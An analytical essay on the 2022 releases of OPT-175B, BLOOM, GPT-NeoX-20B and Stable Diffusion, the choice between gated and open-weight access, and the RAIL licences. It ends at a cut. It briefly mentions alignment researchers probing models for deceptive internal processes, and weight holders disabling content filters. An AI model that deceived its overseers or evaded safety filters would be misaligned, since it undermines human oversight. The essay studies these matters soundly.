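# The 2022 releases of OPT-175B, BLOOM and Stable Diffusion, and the argument that released model weights cannot be recalled

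## Model weights, forms of access and the state of play in 2022

In 2022 several organisations trained very large AI models and made different choices about who could have them. EleutherAI, a decentralised research collective, put a language model online for anyone to download. BigScience, an international collaboration formed around the AI company Hugging Face, did the same with a much larger one, and the company Stability AI did so with an image generator, Stable Diffusion. Meta gave its largest language model, OPT-175B, only to researchers whose applications it approved. Google published papers about its models LaMDA, PaLM and Imagen but did not release the models. The dispute over these decisions concerns one component, the model's weights, because a developer cannot recall copies it has handed out.

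### What weights are

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible next token is, given the tokens before it. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, their account of the BigScience model, write the probability of a text x of T tokens as a product:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

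The weights, also known as parameters, are the numbers that determine these probabilities. They start out meaningless. The initial weights of Meta's OPT models, for example, were drawn at random from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.006 (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022, *OPT*). Training then repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the tokens that actually come next in a large body of text. Image generators have weights too. Google's Imagen learns to remove noise from pictures (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*). It makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing the noise step by step, guided by a caption.

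BLOOM has 176 billion weights. Training them took about three and a half months on 384 data-centre graphics processors in a French state-funded supercomputer. At 16 bits each, the weights take up roughly 350 gigabytes, so a person can download them and store them on an ordinary hard disk.

Hugging Face's announcement of BLOOM, *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022), suggests running the model on eight A100s, the same type of processor that BigScience used to train it. EleutherAI's model is about a ninth of the size, and *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) found that the most economical way to run it was on two high-end consumer graphics cards or a single professional one. Running the largest models in 2022 therefore required powerful hardware as well as the weights, and buying more hardware could not make up for lacking the weights.

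### What a holder of weights can do that an API user cannot

The usual alternative to releasing weights is an application programming interface (API). The user's software sends text to a model on the developer's computers and receives the model's output. The developer can log requests, limit their number and close the user's account.

Someone who has a model's weights can run it locally, where the developer cannot monitor its use. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) listed local use among the benefits of open weights, along with academic research on models' internals and the freedom to modify models.

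Researchers who can use a model only through an API cannot inspect it directly. When Black and colleagues compared their model with OpenAI's GPT-3, they had to rely on estimates of the sizes of the four available versions, because OpenAI had not confirmed them. Zhang and colleagues ran into a related problem. Their OPT-175B recognised hate speech much better than GPT-3, scoring 0.812 against 0.672 in one version of the test (1 would be perfect). They guessed that either OPT had seen a lot of unmoderated social media in training or the API was adding safety mechanisms to GPT-3, but from outside they could not tell which.

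A holder of weights can also alter the model by training it further. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) notes that some APIs offer this as a service. The developer then decides which changes are possible, whereas someone who holds the weights has no such limit and can also weaken or switch off a content filter. The holder can copy the weights and pass them on, which an API user cannot do.

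### Prompting, fine-tuning and elicitation

Prompting means steering a model through its input text, without changing its weights. To get a translation from BLOOM, a user can write "If the original version says [English sentence] then the French version should say" and stop there. The most likely continuation is a sentence in French. A prompt may also include worked examples, which researchers call "shots", so a zero-shot prompt has none and a one-shot prompt has one.

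Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a small data set, at a small fraction of the original cost. For LaMDA, a model built for conversation, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to hold 6,400 dialogues with the system and had other workers mark whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting. Training on those marks produced a version that could score candidate replies, so that the system would return the best one. BigScience fine-tuned BLOOM into BLOOMZ, a variant better at carrying out tasks stated in a prompt, with 13 billion tokens of extra training, less than 4 per cent of the 366 billion in the original run. The gains levelled off after somewhere between 1 and 6 billion tokens.

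Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability, whether by prompting, fine-tuning or adding tools such as a search engine. BLOOM's translation scores illustrate why the term is needed. Le Scao and colleagues used BLEU, which measures how far a translation overlaps with a human one, on a scale up to 100. From English into French, with the prompt just described, BLOOM scored 22.0 without an example and 34.2 with one. In a second test, on informal dialogues, it scored 5.7, which looked like a failure. The score was low largely because the model kept writing after it had finished the translation, and it rose to 37.6 when the researchers cut off the surplus text.

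A latent capability is one that a model's weights support but that tests have not yet brought out. A low score alone does not show whether a capability is absent or latent. Le Scao and colleagues wrote their prompts before BLOOM's release and deliberately did not refine them by trial and error, because they wanted to show what a new user could expect. Their scores are therefore not an upper limit on BLOOM's abilities. Findings about elicitation also cannot safely be assumed to hold for other models. Earlier researchers, who studied only GPT-3, reported that examples in the prompt did not improve results on a broad test of academic knowledge, but Black and colleagues found that GPT-NeoX-20B improved substantially on the same test with five examples.

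### Two precedents: GPT-2 and GPT-3

Developers in 2022 could look to two earlier decisions by OpenAI. In 2019 the company chose a staged release for GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. In a staged release, a developer gives access to wider groups or releases larger models in steps, with time between the steps to look for harm. OpenAI released four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months, from smallest to largest, while it and outside partners studied the effects. It later reported that it had seen no significant misuse, and by the end of the process the full weights were public.

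In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights and offered the model only through an API, its first commercial product. The company chose an API partly because it could adjust access later. At first, users could only send queries.

### Forms of access, from most to least control

A developer keeps the most control when it publishes only a paper. Google did this with PaLM, which Narang and Chowdhery announced in April 2022 in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*. Writers disagree on whether this is a release. Solaiman classifies Imagen as "fully closed", although it also had a paper. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues counted a paper as a form of release in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*, published in May, because other people can learn something from it about how to build the model.

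The next form of access is through an API, which lets outsiders use the model while the developer can monitor, change or end that use. Similarly, a developer may offer only a web page or chat window, which is simpler for the public but less useful to researchers, or it may run a test on a researcher's behalf and send back the results. Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, uses the term "structured access" for letting people interact with a model under controls instead of giving them a copy. The term also covers arrangements other than APIs. For example, Liang and colleagues point out that a developer could let researchers work directly with the weights in a computing environment it controls, so that they can study the model's internals without taking a copy.

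In a gated release, the developer gives the weights only to applicants it approves, on terms it sets. It cannot see what recipients then do with the weights, and a recipient can share the files with someone who was never approved. Solaiman therefore calls gating unreliable as a technical mechanism, though she still regards it as a real barrier.

In an open-weight release, the developer posts the model's weights for public download and can then restrict users only through the licence. These releases differ in what else they include. Solaiman calls a release "fully open" only if every component, including the training data, is available, and gives EleutherAI's earlier models and BLOOM as examples.

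These forms describe access to a finished model, but a developer can also provide the means of making one. Liang and colleagues call the model a direct asset, whether outsiders reach it through the developer, through an API or by holding the weights. Indirect assets are the paper, code, training data and computing power that somebody could use to build their own model. A developer can provide one kind of asset without the other. Google had published the code of an earlier model, the Switch Transformer, without its trained weights, so outsiders had an indirect asset but no direct one. Customers of GPT-3's API could use a working model but could not build another from it.

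Indirect assets such as papers are of limited use on their own. Liang and colleagues argue that a paper leaves out too much for others to rebuild the model in practice, although a detailed enough one could in principle let a rich organisation do so, which would make publishing it equivalent to releasing the weights. They cite the logbook that Meta published with OPT. Over two months of training OPT-175B, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 machines. The team also changed settings mid-run several times to keep training stable. Few papers record such details, and anyone starting from the paper would have to work them out again on hardware of the same scale (Meta used 992 A100s).

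### The models of 2022

The table lists the year's main cases by date, with sizes in parameters. The month of EleutherAI's release and the non-commercial condition on OPT-175B come from *GPT-Free*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

| Model and developer | Date | Size | What was handed out | To whom | Licence for the model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, Google | January | Up to 137 billion | Paper | Any reader | None | Thoppilan and colleagues |
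| GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI | February (paper in April) | 20 billion | Weights, code, partly trained versions | Anyone | Permissive | Black and colleagues; *GPT-Free* |
| PaLM, Google | April | 540 billion | Paper | Any reader | None | Narang and Chowdhery; Liang and colleagues |
| OPT-175B, Meta | May | 175 billion | Weights; code and logbook published separately | Approved researchers in academia, government, civil society and industry | Non-commercial research use | Zhang and colleagues; *GPT-Free* |
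| Imagen, Google | May | 2 billion, plus two enlarging models (600 and 400 million) and a 4.6-billion text encoder | Paper; no code or public demo | Any reader | None | Saharia and colleagues |
| BLOOM, BigScience | July | 176 billion | Weights, code, partly trained versions | Anyone who accepts the licence | Use-restricted (RAIL); code under Apache 2.0 | Le Scao and colleagues; Hugging Face |
| Stable Diffusion, Stability AI | 2022 | — | Hosted use first, then weights | The public | Use-restricted | Solaiman |

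A use-restricted licence allows free copying but forbids listed uses. The main family of these licences is the Responsible AI License (RAIL). EleutherAI's permissive licence belongs to the older tradition of open-source software.

The OPT row covers only the largest of nine models. Meta released the smaller ones, from 125 million parameters upwards, for open download at the same time, but required an application for OPT-175B. *GPT-Free* gives 30 billion parameters as the largest public size, while Zhang and colleagues give 66 billion. The application process for OPT-175B also excluded military researchers and people working with biometric or surveillance data.

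According to Solaiman, Stability AI began with something like a staged release of Stable Diffusion, letting people use a hosted model before it gave out the weights. The weights leaked twelve days after the hosted version opened.

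## EleutherAI and Meta: releasing weights so that outsiders can study them

EleutherAI and Meta both said they released weights in 2022 because researchers outside a few rich companies could not properly study large language models without them. EleutherAI thought restricting access was futile and let anyone download its model, while Meta screened every applicant for its largest model.

### EleutherAI's argument of 2021

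In 2021, while EleutherAI was still working towards an open model like GPT-3, it responded in a blog post to critics' safety concerns about the project. It argued that releasing such a model would be good for society on balance, because more people could then do safety research on it. It reasoned that some safety research needs the weights, that most of the damage had already happened, and that secrecy does not provide security.

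Interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model arrives at its output, needs access to the model itself as well as its answers. EleutherAI added that small models are no substitute, because some abilities worth studying, such as improving with examples in the prompt, become noticeable only in large models. The group also took seriously the possibility that the first AI system to transform society would be a scaled-up transformer, the type of network GPT-3 uses, with no new scientific idea behind it. In that case, researchers could learn about dangerous future systems by studying present ones that were not yet dangerous. EleutherAI was confident that models of GPT-3's size posed no threat to the world as a whole, because GPT-3 already existed and no catastrophe had followed.

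That last inference is weaker than it looks, because outsiders had used GPT-3 only through an API that OpenAI controlled. Their experience was poor evidence about what people would do with the weights. Researchers' need for weights also does not by itself justify releasing them to the public, since a developer can give them to approved researchers or let researchers work on its own machines. EleutherAI therefore also had to show that restricting access would not make anyone safer.

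EleutherAI's main argument was that OpenAI had already revealed the most important information in its GPT-3 paper, which showed that a simple method works if a developer spends enough on it. EleutherAI estimated that more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3's release happened when that paper was published. OpenAI itself had put its lead over imitators at about six months at best. EleutherAI listed six large models from other developers and argued that if its own volunteers could build such a model in their free time with donated computing power, almost anyone could. It also assumed that the most dangerous 1 per cent of actors would cause more than 99 per cent of the damage. Since nobody could keep the technology from those actors, it reasoned, withholding it would mainly deprive everyone else.

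Neither 99 per cent figure rests on a measurement. The conclusion also assumes that the most dangerous actors can pay for training. Withholding the weights is a real obstacle to someone who can run a model but could not afford to train one. EleutherAI's own progress was mixed evidence for the conclusion. GPT-NeoX-20B, the model it released in February 2022, has about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters and was trained on 96 A100 processors provided by CoreWeave. In tests by Black and colleagues, it correctly predicted the last word of a passage 72.0 per cent of the time, close to the largest GPT-3's 75.2 per cent, but it answered only 25.9 per cent of trivia questions correctly, against 40.9 per cent for GPT-3.

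Finally, EleutherAI addressed critics' fear that language models would make it easier to attack the "epistemic commons", the shared information and trust that a society relies on to work out what is true. It replied that the commons was already vulnerable, with or without language models, and that limiting access to them would not fix this. Troll farms, which employ people to post propaganda, were already cheap, and social media algorithms were already spreading disinformation. EleutherAI described restricted access as security through obscurity, a computer security term for protection that lasts only while attackers do not know how a system works. It favoured studying the attacks and developing defences, as people had done with doctored photographs instead of banning Photoshop. It also thought that large companies got credit for safety too easily, because putting a model behind a commercial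 API costs them little or nothing.

This is an argument about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what would have happened without it. If troll farms can already produce propaganda cheaply, a free model adds less harm than it seems. However, the Photoshop comparison does not show that delay is useless, because defences take time to develop. OpenAI used its nine-month staged release of GPT-2 to study the model's effects with outside partners.

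### The quadrillion-parameter exception

EleutherAI made one exception, for models of unprecedented size. It would not release a model such as one with a quadrillion parameters (about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3), because "no one could know what such a system might be capable of".

EleutherAI made the exception because nobody knew what such a model could do, and so accepted that a developer should sometimes withhold weights even without knowing of any particular danger. It thought a model of GPT-3's size was safe to release because GPT-3 was already in use. EleutherAI named no threshold between 175 billion parameters and a quadrillion, and admitted that it was very unclear if and when larger models would show far more dangerous abilities.

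The reasoning therefore works best for a team that reproduces an existing model, because it can look at what happened with the original. The first team to reach a new size has no comparable model to look at.

### How the GPT-NeoX-20B paper changed the case

Black and colleagues repeated the claim about research almost unchanged in their April 2022 paper. They wrote that keeping weights private does too little to prevent misuse and mainly stops researchers outside a few organisations from studying the models. They cited seven works on the limits and ethics of language models, all made possible by earlier public releases.

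Black and colleagues also explained which researchers would use the weights. Researchers in AI ethics, who mostly study harm from present systems, need to document what a model gets wrong. GPT-3 was the only larger model the public could use, but access cost money and the training data was private. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make much more capable future systems pursue the goals people intend, could search a model's internals for deceptive processes and test whether what it had learned about human values would help in training other systems. Black and colleagues regarded GPT-NeoX-20B as a platform for such experiments and did not think the model itself needed to be aligned. They published partly trained versions, saved every 1,000 steps, so that others could study how a model changes during training.

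The argument about dangerous actors changed more. In 2021 EleutherAI had said that nobody could keep the technology away from the worst of them. Black and colleagues now argued that the companies and governments rich enough to train large models were far more likely to do large-scale harm than a random individual. They also called opponents of release inconsistent for not proposing to give up language models themselves. But a developer that withholds its model because it worries about uncontrolled copies can still use the model without contradiction, since it can stop using it at any time.

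The paper also discussed at length the risk that release would speed up research aimed at making models more powerful. Black and colleagues thought the effect would be small. The organisations pushing hardest in that direction already had stronger models, and the most valuable knowledge, that scaling works, was already public. They expected the release to mainly benefit people with less money and equipment, but that group includes people who want to misuse a model as well as researchers.

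EleutherAI had been "quite certain" in 2021 that the release would be good for society. Black and colleagues still concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, but said this depended on "the particular circumstances of this release". They told other developers to think carefully about what they release, how and when. They were defending the release of one 20-billion-parameter model in early 2022, when several organisations had larger ones, and did not claim that every model should be public. They also conceded that a free download is not enough to give everyone access, because fine-tuning GPT-NeoX-20B takes much more computing power than running it, and they offered to help researchers who lacked the hardware.

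### Meta's reasons for sharing OPT-175B

Meta AI explained the decision on 3 May 2022 in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*. Like EleutherAI, it was concerned that only a few well-funded laboratories had full access to large language models, so other researchers could not find out how the models worked or develop ways to detect and reduce harm. Meta wanted outsiders to be able to reproduce results on a shared model.

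Zhang and colleagues also wrote that the research community as a whole should decide what counts as risk, harm, bias and toxicity, and that it can do so only if it has models to study. On this view, a company cannot settle the question internally and then publish a safe model, because outsiders may disagree with its idea of safety.

Joelle Pineau, managing director of Meta AI, told MIT Technology Review that the team had deliberately tried to match both the accuracy and the toxicity of GPT-3. Researchers could not get GPT-3, so Meta would give them something similar. Pineau said that many of her colleagues had worked at universities and knew how far universities had fallen behind industry in their ability to build such models.

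Meta's other reason was energy. If every group that wanted to study a large language model had to train its own, the emissions would add up. Zhang and colleagues estimated that training OPT-175B had caused emissions equivalent to 75 tons of carbon dioxide, against published estimates of 500 tons for GPT-3 and 380 for DeepMind's Gopher. Their estimate roughly doubled when they included preliminary experiments, the smaller models and time lost to breakdowns, and they noted that developers had no standard way of calculating these figures.

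The energy argument for the release is weaker than the research argument. Sharing a model saves energy only if the recipients would otherwise have trained one. Most university groups could not have afforded to, which was the reason for helping them. Companies that could afford it were not allowed to use OPT-175B commercially, so they would still have needed their own model for their products.

### What Meta released, and to whom

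Meta published the code for training and running OPT-175B along with the model's weights. It said in its announcement that the code could run the model on 16 V100s, an older type of data-centre processor. The training log was more than 100 pages long and covered October 2021 to January 2022. Meta did not distribute the training data set, although it had assembled the data from public sources.

Meta first opened the OPT models of up to 30 billion parameters for download, and by 23 May it had added the 66-billion-parameter version, as The Decoder's *Meta releases largest open source AI language model to date* (2022) reported. Anyone could now download a Meta model more than three times the size of GPT-NeoX-20B. The licence for all the OPT models forbade commercial use, so they were not open source in the usual sense, although some press reports called them that.

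Meta thus used size to decide which models anyone could download and which required screening. Size is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Zhang and colleagues themselves cited evidence that abilities may appear suddenly at scales far below 175 billion parameters, and gave this as a reason for studying the smaller models.

Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B*, published on 26 July 2022, described how the company screened applicants. They had a better chance of early access if they linked to earlier publications, wrote from a university or industrial laboratory address and described their planned research in detail. Staff checked each form by hand for accuracy and consistency before sending a download link. These checks could cover only applicants' identities and stated plans.

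By that date more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had asked for access, and Meta had granted it to 668 organisations in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industrial research laboratories. Most requests had not led to access after almost three months, but these figures do not give an approval rate, because the requests came from individuals as well as institutions and Meta was still working through them. EleutherAI did not require people to request access to its model.

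Meta also listed eleven kinds of research that applicants had proposed, including protein design, quantum physics, data compression and translation for languages with little training text. Only two, the moderation of online platforms and the analysis of bias in survey interviews, clearly dealt with social harm. The list may not be representative, but it suggests that many applicants wanted a powerful free model for their own subject and were less interested in the safety questions that Meta had given as its main reason for release.

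### Meta's own tests

Zhang and colleagues tested OPT-175B for toxic and biased output and published the results with the model. In the main toxicity test, the model generated 25 continuations, each 20 tokens long, for each of 10,000 opening phrases from a standard collection. On average, its continuations were more likely to be toxic than those of Davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, or Google's PaLM. All three models produced more toxic text when the opening phrase was more toxic.

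Another test, CrowS-Pairs, measures whether a model assigns higher probability to sentences that express a stereotype than to sentences that contradict it. OPT-175B scored 69.5 and Davinci 67.2 (lower is better). OPT did worse in seven of the nine categories, including gender, race and age. The two models tied on disability, and OPT did better only on religion. On StereoSet, which also tests for stereotypes, they had almost the same overall score.

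The researchers also compared OPT-175B with chatbots in conversation. On a set of prompts about unsafe topics, it scored 0.567, where a higher score means more unsafe replies. Two much smaller systems that Meta researchers had fine-tuned on carefully selected dialogues scored 0.250 and 0.289. The same kind of fine-tuning could therefore have made OPT-175B's conversation safer, and Zhang and colleagues recommended it to anyone building a chatbot from the model.

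Meta's researchers thought OPT-175B's toxicity probably came from its training data, which included a large amount of unmoderated discussion from Reddit. They warned that the model could produce toxic language and stereotypes even after a fairly harmless prompt, and that prompts designed to provoke bad output were "trivial to find". The model also made false statements, repeated itself and followed direct instructions poorly.

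Zhang and colleagues cited more than a dozen papers on methods for reducing toxicity and bias, but left these methods out because their main aim was to replicate GPT-3. They concluded that the technology was "premature for commercial deployment", partly because developers were training models on as much text as possible with hardly any selection. They wanted the data to be scrutinized much more closely first.

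### Releasing a model that its developers considered unready

Meta said it gave the model to hundreds of organisations despite this judgement because research has to come before deployment. Zhang and colleagues wrote that they limited OPT-175B to researchers, under a non-commercial licence, to direct effort towards measuring the limitations of language models before companies deployed them widely. The model's documentation ruled out use in real products. Pineau also acknowledged the model's faults. "We know the model will say things we won’t be proud of," she said, according to WHYY's *As AI language skills grow, so do scientists’ concerns*.

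This account of Meta's purpose is consistent. Researchers studying toxicity need a model that produces it, and a cleaned-up version would have been a worse stand-in for GPT-3. A researcher who reads toxic output in a laboratory is also in a different position from a customer who encounters it in a product.

The answer is less convincing as an account of the safeguards. It assumes that recipients will limit their use of the model to research, and for OPT-175B Meta had only the screening and the licence to ensure this. For the smaller models, which were trained on the same data and which anyone could download, it had only the licence. Meta was willing to rely on the licence alone for a 66-billion-parameter model but not for a 175-billion-parameter one, and its toxicity results don't explain why it drew the line there.

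In July, Meta said it would widen access to OPT-175B step by step and consider uses beyond research later. This resembles a staged release. Meta could refuse new applicants, but it had no technical means of removing the files from the 668 organisations that already had permission to download them.

### Reactions in 2022

Many researchers who had criticised secrecy welcomed the release. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a frequent critic of large language models, applauded Meta's transparency, according to the article that Martin reposted. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face also praised the decision, saying that the more open models there were, the better. Slator reported that Percy Liang of Stanford University called the release an exciting step and said that stronger forms of release let researchers work on deeper questions. Liang also wanted shared standards for deciding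 when to release a model, so that companies would not have to rely only on their own rules.

Critics also objected to the model itself. Vice emphasised OPT's tendency towards racist and biased output and said that researchers had no clear path to reducing such harm in OPT, GPT-3 or PaLM. That is too strong, since Zhang and colleagues had cited methods for reducing it and chosen not to apply them, but Meta did leave the work to the recipients. Williams, in *Meta has built a massive new language AI*, a summary for MIT Technology Review, noted that some researchers had a more basic objection and asked why anyone was building large language models at all, given the harm they could do. If that objection is right, releasing a model for research does not answer it, because studying the models also encourages people to build more of them.

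EleutherAI's argument implies that Meta's release was not open enough. Meta gave access to researchers from companies and governments, the two groups that Black and colleagues considered most likely to do large-scale harm. It turned away individuals without the right affiliation or gave them lower priority. By EleutherAI's reasoning, this kept the model from the people who posed the least danger and would have gained the most. Meta did not treat every well-funded applicant as safe, since it banned military and surveillance researchers, but it could enforce that ban only when they applied.

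Some commentators saw a business interest in Meta's openness. The Next Web (2022) suggested that it could soften criticism of the company's secrecy and that Meta might benefit from outside researchers helping the technology mature. The scientific reasons may still hold, but Meta's support for openness could change if its interests did.

### From OPT to Llama and Muse

Meta's next well-known language model, Galactica, was trained on 48 million scientific articles. *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* recounts that Meta took down its public demonstration of the model after two days, after critics objected that it could produce false or misleading papers. Meta could remove it at once because the company controlled the demonstration.

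In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA and again planned to give the model to AI researchers. Fortune (2023) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company was committed to "this open model of research". Within days of the release somebody leaked LLaMA on the message board 4chan, according to Scientific American's *An Alliance Calling For More Open AI Should Heed Their Own Call*. The leak confirmed the known weakness of gated release, which is that a single recipient can make the files public by sharing them.

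Meta continued to release models after the leak. In July 2023 it made Llama 2 free to most users, and Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, gave a much more commercial explanation than Meta had given for OPT. "We're not a charity," he said in an interview reported by WFAE (2023). Meta expected outside developers to improve the technology and wanted to use their improvements in its own products. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, made an argument similar to EleutherAI's in 2021. He said that OpenAI had nothing to be secretive about, because the methods behind ChatGPT were common property and several start-ups had already developed similar technology. OpenAI and Google accused Meta of putting powerful software into dangerous hands.

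By the time Meta launched Llama 3 in April 2024, other companies were competing with it in open-weight models. Fortune (2024) pointed to the French company Mistral, which former Meta researchers had co-founded, and to Google, which had released its open Gemma models two months earlier. Meta changed course in April 2026 and introduced Muse Spark as a closed model, but this did not affect the copies of OPT and Llama that other people already held. In August 2026 it released weights again, for Muse Glimmer.

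## BigScience and Stability AI: public download under a licence that restricts use

BigScience and Stability AI let anyone download their models, as EleutherAI had done, but their licences prohibited certain uses. BigScience drew up its list of prohibited uses for the language model BLOOM in May 2022. Three months later, Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion under a closely related licence.

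### Why BigScience built BLOOM

BigScience agreed with EleutherAI and Meta that too few people could study large language models, but it also objected to how companies built them. Le Scao and colleagues argued that a developer's choices shape people's lives much as regulations do, except that nobody consults the people affected. A company that picks the training text, languages and tests builds its own values into the model. Giving outsiders a copy afterwards does not undo those choices, so BigScience wanted a broad group of people to make them together.

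Most large language models had been trained mainly on English text. BLOOM covers 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. Hugging Face wrote that BLOOM was the first model with more than 100 billion parameters for almost all of these languages, including Spanish, French and Arabic.

BigScience also wanted to document the training text. CNRS, the French national research organisation, gives one reason in its statement *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*. People who cannot see a model's training text do not know whether the model worked out an answer or had already been trained on it.

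### Participants and public computing time

Hugging Face and French researchers in natural language processing started BigScience in 2021 with a public grant of time on the supercomputer Jean Zay, near Paris. More than 1,200 people registered, and hundreds of them contributed directly to the model, the data or the tools. They included computer scientists, linguists, lawyers, philosophers and anthropologists. The participants divided the work among 30 groups, under an ethical charter they had written together. Le Scao and colleagues counted participants from 38 countries, with the largest number from the United States, while Hugging Face's announcement gave more than 70 countries and 250 institutions.

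The final training run lasted 117 days, from 11 March to 6 July 2022. Le Scao and colleagues reported 1,082,990 hours of computing, almost exactly the total for 384 processors running for 117 days. CNRS had granted 5 million hours, presumably counted differently, and Hugging Face valued the grant at about €3 million. Thanks to France's nuclear power stations, generating the electricity for the run emitted only about 25 tons of carbon dioxide, roughly a third of the researchers' figure for OPT-175B.

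French taxpayers therefore paid for the most expensive part of BLOOM, but the project was not independent of industry. Hugging Face coordinated it, and a well-known open model was good for the company's main business, a website where developers share and run models.

### How BigScience handled the training text

The training text, called ROOTS, consists of 498 data sets totalling 1.61 terabytes. Participants and research groups found 252 sources themselves, partly at events with organisations such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. A general crawl of the web supplied 38 per cent of the text.

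BigScience started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and then added more. Any three participants fluent in another language could add it if they took responsibility for choosing its sources. Fluent speakers also set the rules for filtering out spam in each language. Le Scao and colleagues wanted to avoid the mistakes of cruder filters. In one earlier project, a list of blocked words meant to remove pornography also removed writing by LGBTQ people and text in African American English.

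The text is unevenly divided among the 46 languages. English makes up about 30 per cent of it. The Niger-Congo languages, which include Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu, together account for about 0.4 gigabytes, or less than 0.03 per cent. Chitumbuka has 170 kilobytes, about as much as a short book. BigScience published the size of each language's share, so outsiders can see this imbalance.

BigScience was more cautious with the training text than with the weights. It asked some providers for permission, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, and removed the personal details it could identify, such as social security numbers, from the web crawl. It published only 223 of the 498 data sets because of licences, privacy risks and agreements with the owners, and researchers had to apply for the rest. BLOOM was therefore slightly less open than Solaiman's label "fully open" implies.

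However, the model was trained on all 498 data sets, and anyone could download its weights. People can sometimes use a model to extract personal information from its training data. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, list this among the risks of openly shared models.

### Why BigScience chose a use-restricted licence

BigScience first considered a non-commercial licence, as Meta had chosen for OPT. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Talat and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why the project dropped the idea. Participants found commercial use hard to define, and the risk of harm often depended more on what people did with the model than on whether they made money, since someone could, for example, use it to harass others without earning anything.

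They turned instead to a proposal in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020). Many organisations had published ethical guidelines for AI, but these were not binding. Contractor and colleagues proposed that developers write conditions on behaviour into the licence, so that they could take users who broke them to court. BigScience adapted this proposal for a large language model. In an article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the licence's creators later said that Meta's terms for OPT-175B could count as the same kind of licence.

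BigScience dated the licence 19 May 2022, almost seven weeks before training ended, and published the weights on 12 July, six days after. Jernite and colleagues had written in June that release decisions should rest on an extensive understanding of what the model can do. They planned to test BLOOM during the last phase of training and afterwards, but six days left little time to test the finished model. They also conceded that their bias tests could reveal a problem but not rule one out. The forbidden uses were therefore those that participants could foresee in the spring of 2022.

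### What the licence permits and forbids

The BigScience (2022) licence allows anyone to copy, run, alter and redistribute BLOOM free of charge, including for profit. The copyright permission is perpetual, worldwide and "irrevocable". If BigScience came to regret the release, it could not retrieve downloaded copies or legally withdraw permission from people who had kept to the terms.

The licence covers the weights and anything made from them, but not the code. An attachment lists 13 forbidden uses, including breaking any law and exploiting or harming children. Five others concern what people publish. Users may not spread false information to harm others, misuse personal details, harass people, impersonate them, or publish BLOOM's text without disclosing that a machine wrote it.

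Another five restrictions concern the treatment of people. Users may not let the model make fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights, or use it in the justice system, policing, immigration or asylum. The licence also bans discrimination on legally protected grounds, harmful judgements based on a person's behaviour or personality, and the manipulation of vulnerable groups. The remaining restriction bans medical advice and the interpretation of medical results. According to Jernite and colleagues, BigScience drew partly on the EU's AI Act, then a draft.

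No item mentions weapons or malicious software, so the licence bans using the model for them only where that use is illegal. It has no procedure for adding bans. Only the first item, which bans illegal use, can expand over time, because legislatures pass new laws.

### How the bans pass to altered models

A company that fine-tunes BLOOM for customer service and sells access to the result, for example, must require its users to obey the 13 bans and include the bans in its own contract as "an enforceable provision". It must also give a copy of the licence to anyone who receives the model and mark the files it changed. It may add terms but may not drop any of the bans. A customer who receives the weights and passes them on has the same duties.

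BigScience defined altered models broadly enough to include BLOOMZ, the project's own fine-tuned version, and even a new model trained on BLOOM's output to behave like BLOOM. Running the model for others over the internet also counts as distribution, so the duties apply to a company that does this even if it never shares the files.

One clause in BigScience's licence comes close to a power of recall. It reserves BigScience's rights to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise" and to update the model electronically, and it requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. But BigScience had no means of exercising these rights over copies on other people's disks. A lawyer writing for the software company Sonar thought many businesses would find the clause even harder to accept than the ethical bans, because it would give an outsider control over their running systems.

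### Who could enforce the licence

A copyright owner can normally sue someone who breaks the conditions of a licence, and a court can order that person to stop or pay damages. BLOOM's licence leaves it unclear who would sue, because BigScience named the licensor as "the participants of BigScience", a group of more than a thousand people.

The licence's wording also leaves unclear who can or must enforce its restrictions. *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (Mitchell, 2023), a lawyer's reading of the general version of the licence, gives an example in which BigScience publishes a model, a company improves it, and somebody uses the improved version to harass a person online. Mitchell could not tell whether the victim or BigScience could sue, or whether the company had to. The licence requires the company to make the bans enforceable but does not clearly require it to enforce them. Mitchell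 thought a stronger licence could require developers to act against violators and report suspected abuse, and could give victims the right to sue.

The preamble to Hugging Face's *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License*, a later Stable Diffusion licence, is a little clearer about the purpose of the bans, which it gives as letting the licensor enforce them against misuse.

Even a licensor who wants to sue may not own anything that copyright protects. Lemley and Henderson (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that weights probably lack the human authorship copyright requires, because a computer produces them, and are probably functional objects that copyright does not cover in any case. The Sonar lawyer had the same doubt and wrote that anyone accused of breaking such a licence could sensibly argue first that they never needed one.

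Without copyright, the licensor would have to rely on contract law. A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who clicked "accept" on Hugging Face's website may be bound, but someone who got the file from a friend or from a leak may not be.

### Has anyone enforced it?

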